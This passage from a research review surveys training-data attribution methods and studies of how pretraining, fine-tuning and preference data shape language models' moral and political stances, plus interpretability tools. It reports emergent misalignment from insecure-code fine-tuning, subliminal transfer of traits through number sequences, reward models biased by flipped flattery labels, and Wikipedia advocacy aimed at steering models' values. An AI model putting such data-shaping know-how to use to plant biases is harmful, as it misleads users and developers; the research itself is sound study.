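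The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters, far too many to store. Roger Grosse and colleagues, who in 2023 were the first to apply influence functions at the scale of large language models, used an approximation called EK-FAC. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights combines the layer's inputs with the loss gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC treats these two vectors as statistically independent, so each block splits into two much smaller matrices that are easy to invert. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a block of about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 34 million between them. EK-FAC then corrects the result by using the data to measure the curvature along each of the directions the two matrices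 define. Without this correction, the method is called K-FAC.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature. A small training step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, which changes $S$ by about $-\eta\, \nabla S \cdot \nabla L(z)$, so comparing the two gradients shows whether the example pushed the verdict up or down. TrackStar, a 2025 method, adds back a rough version of the curvature. It compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are, and estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. Some directions can dominate the gradients of the test prompts when all the prompts share a format, so TrackStar also gives those directions less weight.

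Finally, TrackStar scales every vector to length 1. This keeps a few texts with very large gradients from ranking first in every list, but the score no longer predicts the size of any change. A text with a score of 0.3 might be responsible for 0.001 of $S$ or for 0.1. TrackStar can therefore rank the texts behind a verdict, but it can't show whether any of them was a main basis for it.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It treats the whole training run as one function that takes a weight for every example and returns $S$, then differentiates that function exactly. The calculation works back from the last training step to the first, adding up how a change in each example's weight would have altered every update. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to training robots from demonstrations, explains that the underlying algorithm, REPLAY, stores only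 a few checkpoints instead of saving the model after every step.

Exact differentiation is useful only if a small change in the weights has a correspondingly small and regular effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so developers have to modify them first. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports such modifications for models of up to 2 billion parameters.

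Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Earlier methods could therefore predict only how a new model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom also hold all the random choices fixed and ask how a particular model would have turned out if its training data had been different, which is the relevant question when explaining a verdict that an existing model has given.

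MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each quantity it explains. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that one pass can handle any weighted sum of quantities. A researcher could therefore trace a model's average verdict over 200 prompts about theft in one pass, though the result wouldn't show which texts mattered for which prompt.

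### Do the estimates match retraining?

The standard check is to remove many random subsets of the training data, one at a time, retrain the model without each, and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. The result is usually reported as a rank correlation, where 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order and 0 means the predicted order is unrelated to the actual one. To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the examples at a time. For a small image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

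These results are impressive, but the test favors the method because removing a random 1% of the texts takes a few from every subject and never removes a whole subject. MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it still predicts a group's effect by adding individual scores, so for the five ratings it would also predict −0.24 instead of −0.60. The Gemma test also covered only instruction fine-tuning, and a verdict may depend more on pretraining.

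Methods that follow the training run need less computation but have their own errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) sorts these errors by source and offers a correction for the largest error in how such methods are set up. That error comes from ignoring AdamW, the optimiser that much modern training uses instead of plain gradient descent. Much of the remaining error depends on the learning rate and on how many training steps the method follows.

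Sindlinger and colleagues test whether the training texts that a method ranks highest have the property that a model's answer depends on. They chose properties they could filter out of a corpus, either a grammatical construction or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on the full corpus and another without the sentences containing the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had apparently made the difference for those items. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from the removed set. The models followed the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

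At best, 86% of the top ten results had the right construction for sentences such as "There are few cars", compared with 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best figure was 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

Many of the apparent misses were reasonable. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The results for facts are more worrying. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling the gradients to length 1, which lets a single name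 dominate a very short sentence.

It is hard to tell how much of this is error in the method. Models can learn to favour a frequently mentioned name without learning the fact, so sentences about Paris alone may really raise the probability of "Paris". Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which suggests the models drew on a lot of indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some differences between the two may be due to chance.

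Moral verdicts are probably harder to trace than grammar. The test requires a feature that particular sentences carry and that researchers can filter out. Grammatical constructions meet this requirement fairly well. But a model could pick up the view that urgent need can outweigh property rights from fables, court reports and arguments about tax, few of which mention stolen medicine. Good results on grammar are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find the sources of a moral verdict.

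### Do the methods agree with one another?

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods from four families. One family compares gradients, one compares the model's own internal states, one uses separate models that represent the meaning of a text as a vector, and one counts shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets each, and used every method to score 1,000 documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

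Methods from different families mostly disagreed. Rankings from gradients were almost uncorrelated with those from the separate meaning models. In an easier test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when shared-word methods were paired with meaning models. These patterns held across models and datasets.

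The disagreement shows that which texts count as "the most influential" depends heavily on the choice of method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could exploit this by picking the method that supports their claim. A company defending a verdict might report the method that traces it to medical ethics textbooks, while a critic could report one that traces it to melodramas. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models to find out which methods were right, and agreement between the methods wouldn't have proved them right either. A list of texts therefore means little until a retraining test has confirmed it, or at least until methods from different families agree.

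### Shared wording and shared meaning

Attribution may find texts that resemble the prompt in wording, whether or not they relate to its meaning. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Grosse's team inspected the texts EK-FAC ranked highest and found that surface features seemed to drive the scores more than meaning did. Sindlinger and colleagues also report that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state a given fact. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In another study they cite, documents supporting a fact were among EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases, even for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

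Their own experiment had more mixed results. BM25 was perfect on reflexives, where matching the word "himself" is enough, and about equal to the best influence method on one other construction. It did worse on the remaining grammar and on facts. *Influcoder* (2026) also cites a benchmark on which influence methods consistently beat simpler ones at tracing facts and filtering toxic text. Schoenegger and Roth inspected examples by hand and found that gradient methods often grouped texts with a similar structure or kind of answer even when they shared few words, whereas BM25 tended to match repeated phrases in the prompt templates. There is also some evidence that influence scores reflect more abstract similarities in larger models.

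Methods based on meaning still have this problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that even models trained to represent meaning struggle when two texts share most of their words but differ in one attribute or relation. The prompts about stealing medicine "for" and "from" a dying child differ in this way. So a similarity search could easily return texts about robbing sick children as support for the verdict that stealing *for* one is justified.

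Researchers can reduce the bias by tracing a contrast. Most studies trace the loss on a whole sentence, which depends on every word in it. Sindlinger and colleagues instead took a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, and subtracted the influence on the incorrect sentence from the influence on the correct one, so the effects of the shared words largely cancelled. For reflexives and one other construction, the search didn't work well without this step. $S$ is already a contrast between approval and disapproval of the same prompt. A researcher could also trace the difference in $S$ between the "for" sentence and the "from" sentence. This should favour texts relevant to the purpose of the theft over texts that merely mention medicine.

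### Verdicts shaped by preferences and rewards

Everything so far concerns texts that a model learns to predict. Where post-training relies on raters' choices between two answers to a prompt $x$, developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, $r$, which scores answers in the raters' place. Its loss is low when it scores the chosen answer $y^+$ well above the rejected answer $y^-$:

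$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The influence function needs no new derivation, since this loss simply takes the place of the loss for predicting text.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions can find biased ratings. They took 15,000 comparisons and reversed some of the choices, about 7% to favour longer answers in one experiment and about 4% to favour flattering ones in another. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and estimated how much each comparison worsened its performance on a small set of well-chosen comparisons. For a randomly chosen pair of one reversed and one untouched comparison, the method gave the reversed one the worse score about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other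 scoring methods did so about 60% of the time.

They then examined the original ratings without reversing any. Human annotators judged that 47 of the 100 comparisons the method rated most harmful were mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also used influence scores to filter out noisy comparisons and obtained stronger reward models.

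This is probably the most practical form of attribution for someone who suspects raters taught a model to be lenient. But the method measures harm relative to comparisons the researcher picks as a standard. When Min and colleagues took their standard from a different dataset, their success rate dropped to 62%. To find ratings that made a model too lenient about theft, a researcher would have to supply cases in which the stricter answer is clearly better. The trace then rests on a moral premise, though perhaps one that hardly anyone disputes.

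Reinforcement learning complicates the target quantity itself, because the model generates its own training examples. Removing one answer changes the next update, and the slightly different model then writes different answers in every later round. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the leave-one-out effect to include both consequences. They follow the displacement $\Delta$ of the parameters that results from the removal, through step $j$ of round $t$:

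$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(0)}$$

The first term carries the displacement from one update to the next. The second adds the effect of the model producing different answers because it began the round with different parameters.

Looking several rounds ahead matters because a sample's early effect can be misleading. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found training samples that looked harmful at first but improved the final behaviour. Their estimates correlated only weakly with the results of retraining, at 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated movement tasks, though a simpler gradient method did worse, at 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the second term made almost no difference, but they caution that this may not hold in other settings.

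Even rough scores can help clean data. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text, and discarding the samples with the worst scores made the training more than three times as fast. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a simpler comparison of gradients to the post-training of language models, and finds that the scores depend on the quality of the reference examples. These gains show that the scores are right often enough to improve an average, but correctly explaining one verdict is a much higher standard. The scores are also difficult to test properly. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) notes that obtaining the rewards and gradients usually means generating new answers, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

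A trace through reinforcement learning, if it succeeds, leads to an answer that the model itself once wrote, perhaps a sympathetic reply about a desperate parent, and to the score that answer received. A researcher would have to continue through the reward model to the raters' comparisons to learn why the answer scored well, and go back to pretraining to learn why the model wrote it at all. Zhu and Cangelosi mention a method called SOURCE that is meant to handle training in several stages, but none of the experiments described here follows a single verdict through all of these steps.

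## Which training data shapes models' moral judgments?

Retraining a large model from scratch to explain one verdict is too expensive to do routinely. Researchers have mostly studied smaller questions, such as how a few hundred documents change a small model, or how one stage of post-training changes the opinions a model expresses. Their results concern animal welfare, immigration and party politics rather than stolen medicine, but they indicate what tracing the medicine verdict to training data could establish.

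### Advocates' edits to Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and related subjects. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examined 125 of the group's edits across 115 pages. Nearly every large pretraining corpus includes Wikipedia, and developers usually give it extra weight, so a small campaign there could plausibly reach many models.

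Their first experiment used TrackStar, which ranks texts by how closely their gradients match a query's. They paired 36 animal-welfare sections with other sections of the same articles, such as a company's history, and ranked all 72 with Llama 3.1 8B. For 80 queries about animal welfare ("What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?"), the animal-welfare sections filled 68% of the top five places. For 90 general queries about the same organisations ("How many stores does Supermarket D have?"), those sections filled 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Pairing sections within an article is a sensible control, because the company's name alone can't explain the difference.

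The second experiment used MAGIC, which estimates the effect of removing a document by differentiating through the whole training run. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They repeated this with five random orderings of the documents. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare queries were all edits. For the general queries, four to six of the top ten were edits.

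They checked the estimates in each of the ten runs by leaving out five subsets of documents, and the predicted order was right every time. A random ordering of five subsets has a 1 in 120 chance of being right, so ten successes are good evidence that the calculation worked. However, the p-value reported for each run, below $10^{-23}$, looks far too small for a test on five subsets.

Finally, they fine-tuned one model on the edits alone and another on the random passages alone, and compared their perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower figure means better prediction. On the animal-welfare text, the first model scored 8.4, 32% lower than the second model's 12.4. The original model scored 11.9. The abstract describes the test text as held out, but the methods section describes testing both models on the two sets of text used for fine-tuning, so some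 of the improvement may be memorisation.

These results show fairly clearly that reading about animal welfare helps a model predict text about animal welfare. The paper's subtitle makes the larger claim that Wikipedia advocacy "shapes LLM values", but many of the queries ask for facts, and a model can learn that a chain promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens without becoming any more likely to call cages wrong. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation, and that animal-welfare text by other writers would be a better control. The MAGIC experiment ranked the edits only against random passages, so almost any text about farm animals might have filled the top ten.

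The experiments don't remove the edits from any model's pretraining either. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a frontier model. They reach this estimate partly by comparing 15 trillion tokens of pretraining with about 1 trillion for their small model, then allowing for the extra weight that Wikipedia receives. But they measured the effects after fine-tuning on sets in which the edits were half or all of the documents. In pretraining, the 118 short edited sections would be a minute fraction of the text, so the fine-tuning effects are the wrong baseline for the estimate.

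The paper discloses that one of its three authors belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and it recommends Wikipedia editing to advocacy organisations as a cheap way to influence AI. These ties are no reason to reject the measurements, but they make independent replication more valuable.

### Asserting and describing

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) measured stance more directly, using 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. Each pair was meant to differ in only one of ten features of wording. In one pair, the first passage says there is a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and the second says there is a "protocol" for doing so. For each feature, they fine-tuned a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it.

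They tested the models on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favours the animals, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two use nearly the same vocabulary about animal welfare, so knowing the vocabulary gives little advantage to either. The score for each question is

$$\frac{1}{n_a}\log p(\text{pro-animal answer}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_b}\log p(\text{other answer})$$

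where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the lengths of the answers in tokens. Like $S$, this compares two verdicts on the same prompt, so it is much closer to a moral judgment than the loss on a query about a supermarket. The table gives the average score after training on passages with the feature, minus the average after training on passages without it.

| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
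|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

*Not statistically significant.

The tenth feature, writing in the first person, made no significant difference. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, and that text describing a scene teaches the model only about the scene.

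That reading is plausible for Llama, but the evidence is mixed. Certainty and hedging are near opposites, so they should have effects of similar size in opposite directions. On Mistral, however, hedging had a clear effect and certainty had almost none. Brazilek and Dunn also note that the pro-animal answers use slightly more declarative sentences and the other answers slightly more concessive ones, so a model fine-tuned on confident prose might prefer the pro-animal answer partly for its style. The two passages about ventilation shafts also differ in more than vocabulary, because the "protocol" passage replaces cruelty with contamination risk as the reason for acting.

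Before fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's average score was +0.774, and most of the fine-tuning lowered it. Among the passages with the feature present, only those for moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised it. For most features, therefore, the "pro-animal" wording weakened an existing preference less than the alternative did.

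These results and those of the Wikipedia study could both be true of the same model, though they seem to conflict. In the Wikipedia study, the most influential edits were full of concrete, dated detail, such as a restaurant group's commitment to phase out battery-cage eggs. Edits consisting of scorecard ratings or brief political position statements did not consistently rank near the top. But "concrete" means different things in the two studies, which also measured different outcomes. Names, dates and commitments help a model predict a query about a company's egg policy. Brazilek and Dunn tested whether sensory detail, such as the feel of cold steel in a ventilation shaft, changes which of two conclusions a model prefers. That kind of detail doesn't help a model predict the egg policy query.

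The second paper does weaken the first paper's perplexity result. Brazilek and Dunn had measured perplexity too, and found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. When they rebuilt those passages so that both versions contained similar amounts of animal-welfare vocabulary, the effects almost disappeared. The models had been learning words like "cruelty" rather than the view that something is cruel. The perplexity result in the Wikipedia study could have the same explanation, since random Wikipedia passages contain little of that vocabulary.

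They had also tried MAGIC on their matched pairs. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the data. Their explanation is that two passages differing in one feature have nearly identical gradients, so the order of training matters more than the difference between them. MAGIC worked in the Wikipedia study because the documents were about different subjects. To explain the medicine verdict, a researcher would often need to compare passages that differ only slightly, such as a story in which the thief is forgiven and a similar one in which the thief isn't.

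### Which stage sets a model's stance

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it can change a model's stated opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved versions of four Llama and Qwen models at intervals during post-training and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

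The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and an earlier chatbot, and Alpaca contains synthetic examples of following instructions. Training on WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead made the same base model more supportive of immigration, by 0.15.

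The datasets themselves lean the same way. In WildChat, 72% of the examples relevant to the test topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they could easily set a model's stance on immigration without meaning to.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-optimisation methods. PPO uses reinforcement learning and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. SimPO also compares the two answers, but doesn't need the starting model and largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. They report that, with two standard preference datasets, these methods changed stances little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers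 mostly take the same position and differ in style. Some changes were larger than this summary suggests. On climate change, support rose by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO, more than the shift that Alpaca produced on immigration.

One experiment tested what the methods do when the answers really disagree, using a generated supporting answer and a generated opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supporting answers marked as preferred, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support on immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO. With the opposing answers marked as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition. The same comparisons thus produced quite different stances depending on the training method and on what the model already tended to say, so the raters' preferences alone don't fully explain a model's stance.

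Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the opinions in the data more systematically. They took questions from American surveys on which two groups' most common answers differ: Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each comparison they built 11 training sets, in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They trained three base models along five paths, each beginning with supervised fine-tuning. Some paths added DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to one prompt), or both. They then computed

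$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the answers that match the first and second group's most common answer. A model that reproduced the balance of its training set would score 0.6 when 60% of the examples were Democratic. After supervised fine-tuning on that mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72. With 40% Democratic examples it scored 0.26.

The next table shows that model's average amplification on the party questions. Amplification is how many percentage points further the agreement score is from an even split than the training mixture is. "Covered" questions appeared in training in different words, and "uncovered" ones didn't.

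| Training path | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | +13.8 | −4.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 |

Other models and groups gave broadly similar results. On questions the training data didn't cover, the models still moved towards the majority in the data, but mostly by less than expected from the mixture. Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

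Counting only a model's most probable answer would be expected to produce some amplification. If a model gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, it would have copied the mixture exactly, but its most probable answer would always be Democratic. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. The imbalance still grew on covered questions, but by less for every path, and the growth shrank most for supervised fine-tuning alone.

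A further check raises more doubt about whether the models had learned opinions. Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey's answer options but left the option numbers in place. In most cases the effect reversed as well, so that more Democratic training examples led to more Republican answers. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to pick certain numbers. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying answers in ordinary prose. Their finding that fine-tuning data sets a model's stance is therefore more secure than Liu and colleagues' finding, even though they varied the data less finely.

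### Influences with no visible moral content

Training data can shape a model's moral judgments without mentioning morality. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known example, an experiment by Betley and colleagues published the same year. They fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise objectionable answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model designed for code.

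Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. The second control is more informative because the code was still flawed, but the answers no longer gave bad code to someone who presumably wanted good code. One natural interpretation is that the models learned something about how to treat the user. If so, the data had moral content in the conduct it showed rather than in its words. A search for training texts that resemble the medicine sentence would have missed it.

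Cloud and colleagues reported an even stranger effect in 2025. They prompted a model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. Another model, fine-tuned on those numbers alone, sometimes acquired the obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training small additional matrices. The paper concentrates on models with public parameters because OpenAI, whose models showed the effect reliably, doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

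Liu and colleagues tested whether political and religious leanings can spread in a similar way through distillation, the common practice of training a small model on a larger one's answers. They took pairs of Llama models that they had trained to lean towards opposite groups, and had each model answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on these answers and gave the smaller models the survey questions. On average, the smaller models leaned slightly towards the same group as the larger model whose answers they learned from, although none of the distillation questions asked for an opinion on the survey topics.

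On covered questions, opposed teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 percentage points on average, while their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. So between 2% and 9% of the teachers' difference passed to the students.

Some of that may again be a habit of choosing particular numbers. On the common-sense test, which has two numbered options, opposed teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose option 1. But the leanings also passed through the general-knowledge test, which has lettered options, and through written solutions to mathematics problems, so option numbers can't be the whole explanation. The students were also trained with LoRA, so the doubt about the number sequences applies to this result too until someone repeats it without LoRA.

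Arithmetic answers carry no information about whether it is right to steal medicine, so anyone assessing a verdict could easily condemn their influence. A verdict that rested mainly on them would be as accidental as a belief caused by a pill. The distillation results give little reason to think that verdicts rest mainly on such answers. Emergent misalignment is a more serious worry, because in that case a narrow dataset changed behaviour across many subjects.

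### What the four demands require of such findings

The first requirement for an explanation of a verdict is that it cite a main basis, meaning a cause without which the verdict would have been different or much weaker. Most of these experiments show only that adding data can change a model. Bhatia and colleagues come closest to identifying a main basis. When they replaced one fine-tuning dataset with another, the same base model took on a different stance, so the dataset was clearly a large part of the explanation for those models. In the experiments of Brazilek and Dunn, however, the preference for animals existed before fine-tuning began. Its main basis must lie in pretraining or in the way the test questions are written, and neither of their experiments examines the pretraining text.

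The second requirement is that the cause of a moral judgment be sensitive to what matters morally. Most of the evidence suggests that the models' judgments don't meet it, which supports debunking them. The models' answers changed with the share of training examples that gave one party's answer, how confident the prose was, how the options were numbered and which training algorithm was used, none of which affects whether an act is wrong.

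The effect of confident wording is a particular problem for the hope that models inherit knowledge from good writers. Careful writers hedge when their grounds are weak, so confidence in honest prose can be a useful sign that the grounds are strong. But Brazilek and Dunn assigned confidence to passages by design, and Llama's stance still followed it.

These results don't show that models are insensitive to good reasons, because none of the experiments compares sound arguments with bad ones written in the same tone. A researcher could use the same method to make that comparison, fine-tuning one model on sound arguments about theft in emergencies and another on equally confident but fallacious ones, then testing both on new cases. If the first model handled the new cases better, that would be some of the best evidence training data could provide for a vindicating account.

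Studies of training stages are most useful for the third demand, that the conditions under which a judgment arose still hold, because they can show whether an early influence survives later training. Liu and colleagues gave Llama a Republican leaning and then reversed it with a second stage of training. When they halved the change made by the second stage, 59% of the model's Democratic answers turned Republican, compared with 1% for models that had leaned Democratic throughout. Two models could therefore give the same verdict while one still carried the opposite tendency from earlier in its training. Training experiments cannot show whether the social conditions assumed by the writers of the training texts still exist, which is the other part of this demand. That requires reading the texts and knowing current conditions, for example to judge whether advice written for places served by a lone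 druggist suits a city with an emergency department.

No experiment of this kind can meet the fourth demand, that the account include every relevant reason. A fine-tuning set of 100 passages leaves out nearly everything the model learned in pretraining, which makes the experiment easy to interpret. Even a complete ranking of the pretraining corpus could rank a file of insecure code highly without showing why it mattered. And if nobody had written down a good reason for taking the medicine, the ranking could not include it.

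## What inside a model produces a moral verdict?

Training experiments can show that certain texts change a model's verdicts. To find out what produces a verdict in the finished model, researchers change parts of the computation while the model processes a prompt and check whether the verdict changes.

### Tests on a pair of prompts

Most of these experiments start from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ as little as possible, such as the ones about stealing medicine "for" and "from" a dying child. If the approval score $S$ is 0.40 for the first prompt and −0.50 for the second, the gap of 0.90 shows that the verdict depends on the changed word. It doesn't show why, because the model might distinguish the purpose of the theft or might merely have learned that condemnation tends to follow "stealing from".

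Patching looks for the components that carry the difference. If a researcher copies the output of one attention head, $h$, from the "for" run into the "from" run, the head's effect is the change in the score:

$$e_h = S(\text{"from" prompt, with } h \text{ copied from the "for" run}) - S(\text{"from" prompt})$$

If $S$ rises from −0.50 to −0.41, the effect is 0.09, a tenth of the gap. Something in the head's output differs between the two prompts and influences the answer. It could be the purpose of the theft, the danger to the child or just the preposition. Patching can also identify the wrong part of the model, as Liga and colleagues note, citing earlier work. Copying one head's output puts the model in a state that neither prompt would produce, so the answer may change through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

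Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a component. Liga and colleagues replace a head's output with its average, which removes whatever was specific to the current prompt. If this shrinks the gap from 0.90 to 0.70, about a fifth of the model's preference depended on that head. But removing any part of a network can do general damage, so the drop means little without comparing it to the drop from removing random heads. Even a clear result doesn't show that the head makes the moral judgment, because it may only move information about the word "from" to the position where later components form the verdict.

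### Directions, features and steering

Other methods look for directions in the model's hidden states. The simplest is the difference-in-means direction. A researcher collects a set $A$ of prompts with some property, such as serious harm to a person, and a set $B$ without it, and subtracts one average hidden state from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j$$

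Once we scale $v$ to length 1, $v \cdot h$ measures how far a new hidden state $h$ lies along that direction. If the "from" prompt scores well above the "for" prompt, the hidden states separate the two thefts the same way they separate harmful acts from harmless ones.

A property that researchers can read from a hidden state may have no effect on the answer. Liga and colleagues found ten attention heads in each model that influence moral verdicts, and trained a simple classifier on what those heads add to the hidden state. The classifier identified whether a phrase concerned morals, prudence, manners, taste or evidence with 83% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The same kind of classifier did equally well on ten heads chosen at random, so its accuracy on the first ten is almost no evidence of what they contribute to a verdict.

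Steering tests for an effect by adding the direction with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If adding the harm direction to the "for" prompt lowers $S$, the later layers respond to that direction. However, ordinary prompts may never move the hidden state that far, and a large addition can disrupt the model in other ways. Removing the direction, $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, better tests how much it contributes to the verdict on an ordinary prompt.

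All of this requires the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds its own directions. It approximates each hidden state as

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + b$$

where each $d_i$ is a feature, $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is on the prompt, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training forces all but a few of the $f_i$ to be zero, in the hope that each remaining feature will correspond to something a person can name. If one feature is active on both medicine prompts and on other thefts, it probably has to do with stealing. But a feature is a term in an approximation, so finding one doesn't show that the model computes with it, and whatever the approximation leaves out is invisible to the method.

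### Directions for five moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these methods to Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from moral psychology and sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues studied seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. They gathered a little over 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation and, as a control, the same number describing breaches of ordinary social convention. The direction for care is the average hidden state for the care scenarios minus the average for the breaches of convention.

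Without the control, a "moral" direction might only separate scenarios in which someone misbehaves from scenarios in which nobody does. Even with it, the direction may partly represent how bad an act is, since mocking a cancer patient is much worse than most breaches of convention. Yu and colleagues checked that the moral scenarios don't use consistently more negative words, but that doesn't rule out a difference in severity.

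Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation tended to lie further along its direction than posts in the non-moral baseline, so the models had learned the distinctions before post-training. The separation was modest, however. For authority, the easiest foundation to separate, a random post outscored a random baseline post about 61% of the time in a typical base model, where chance would give 50%. For loyalty the figure was 56%. These figures also come from whichever layer separated the posts best. Real posts are a hard test for directions built from one-sentence scenarios, so a small effect is still interesting, but the phrase "highly separable" that Yu and colleagues use seems too strong.

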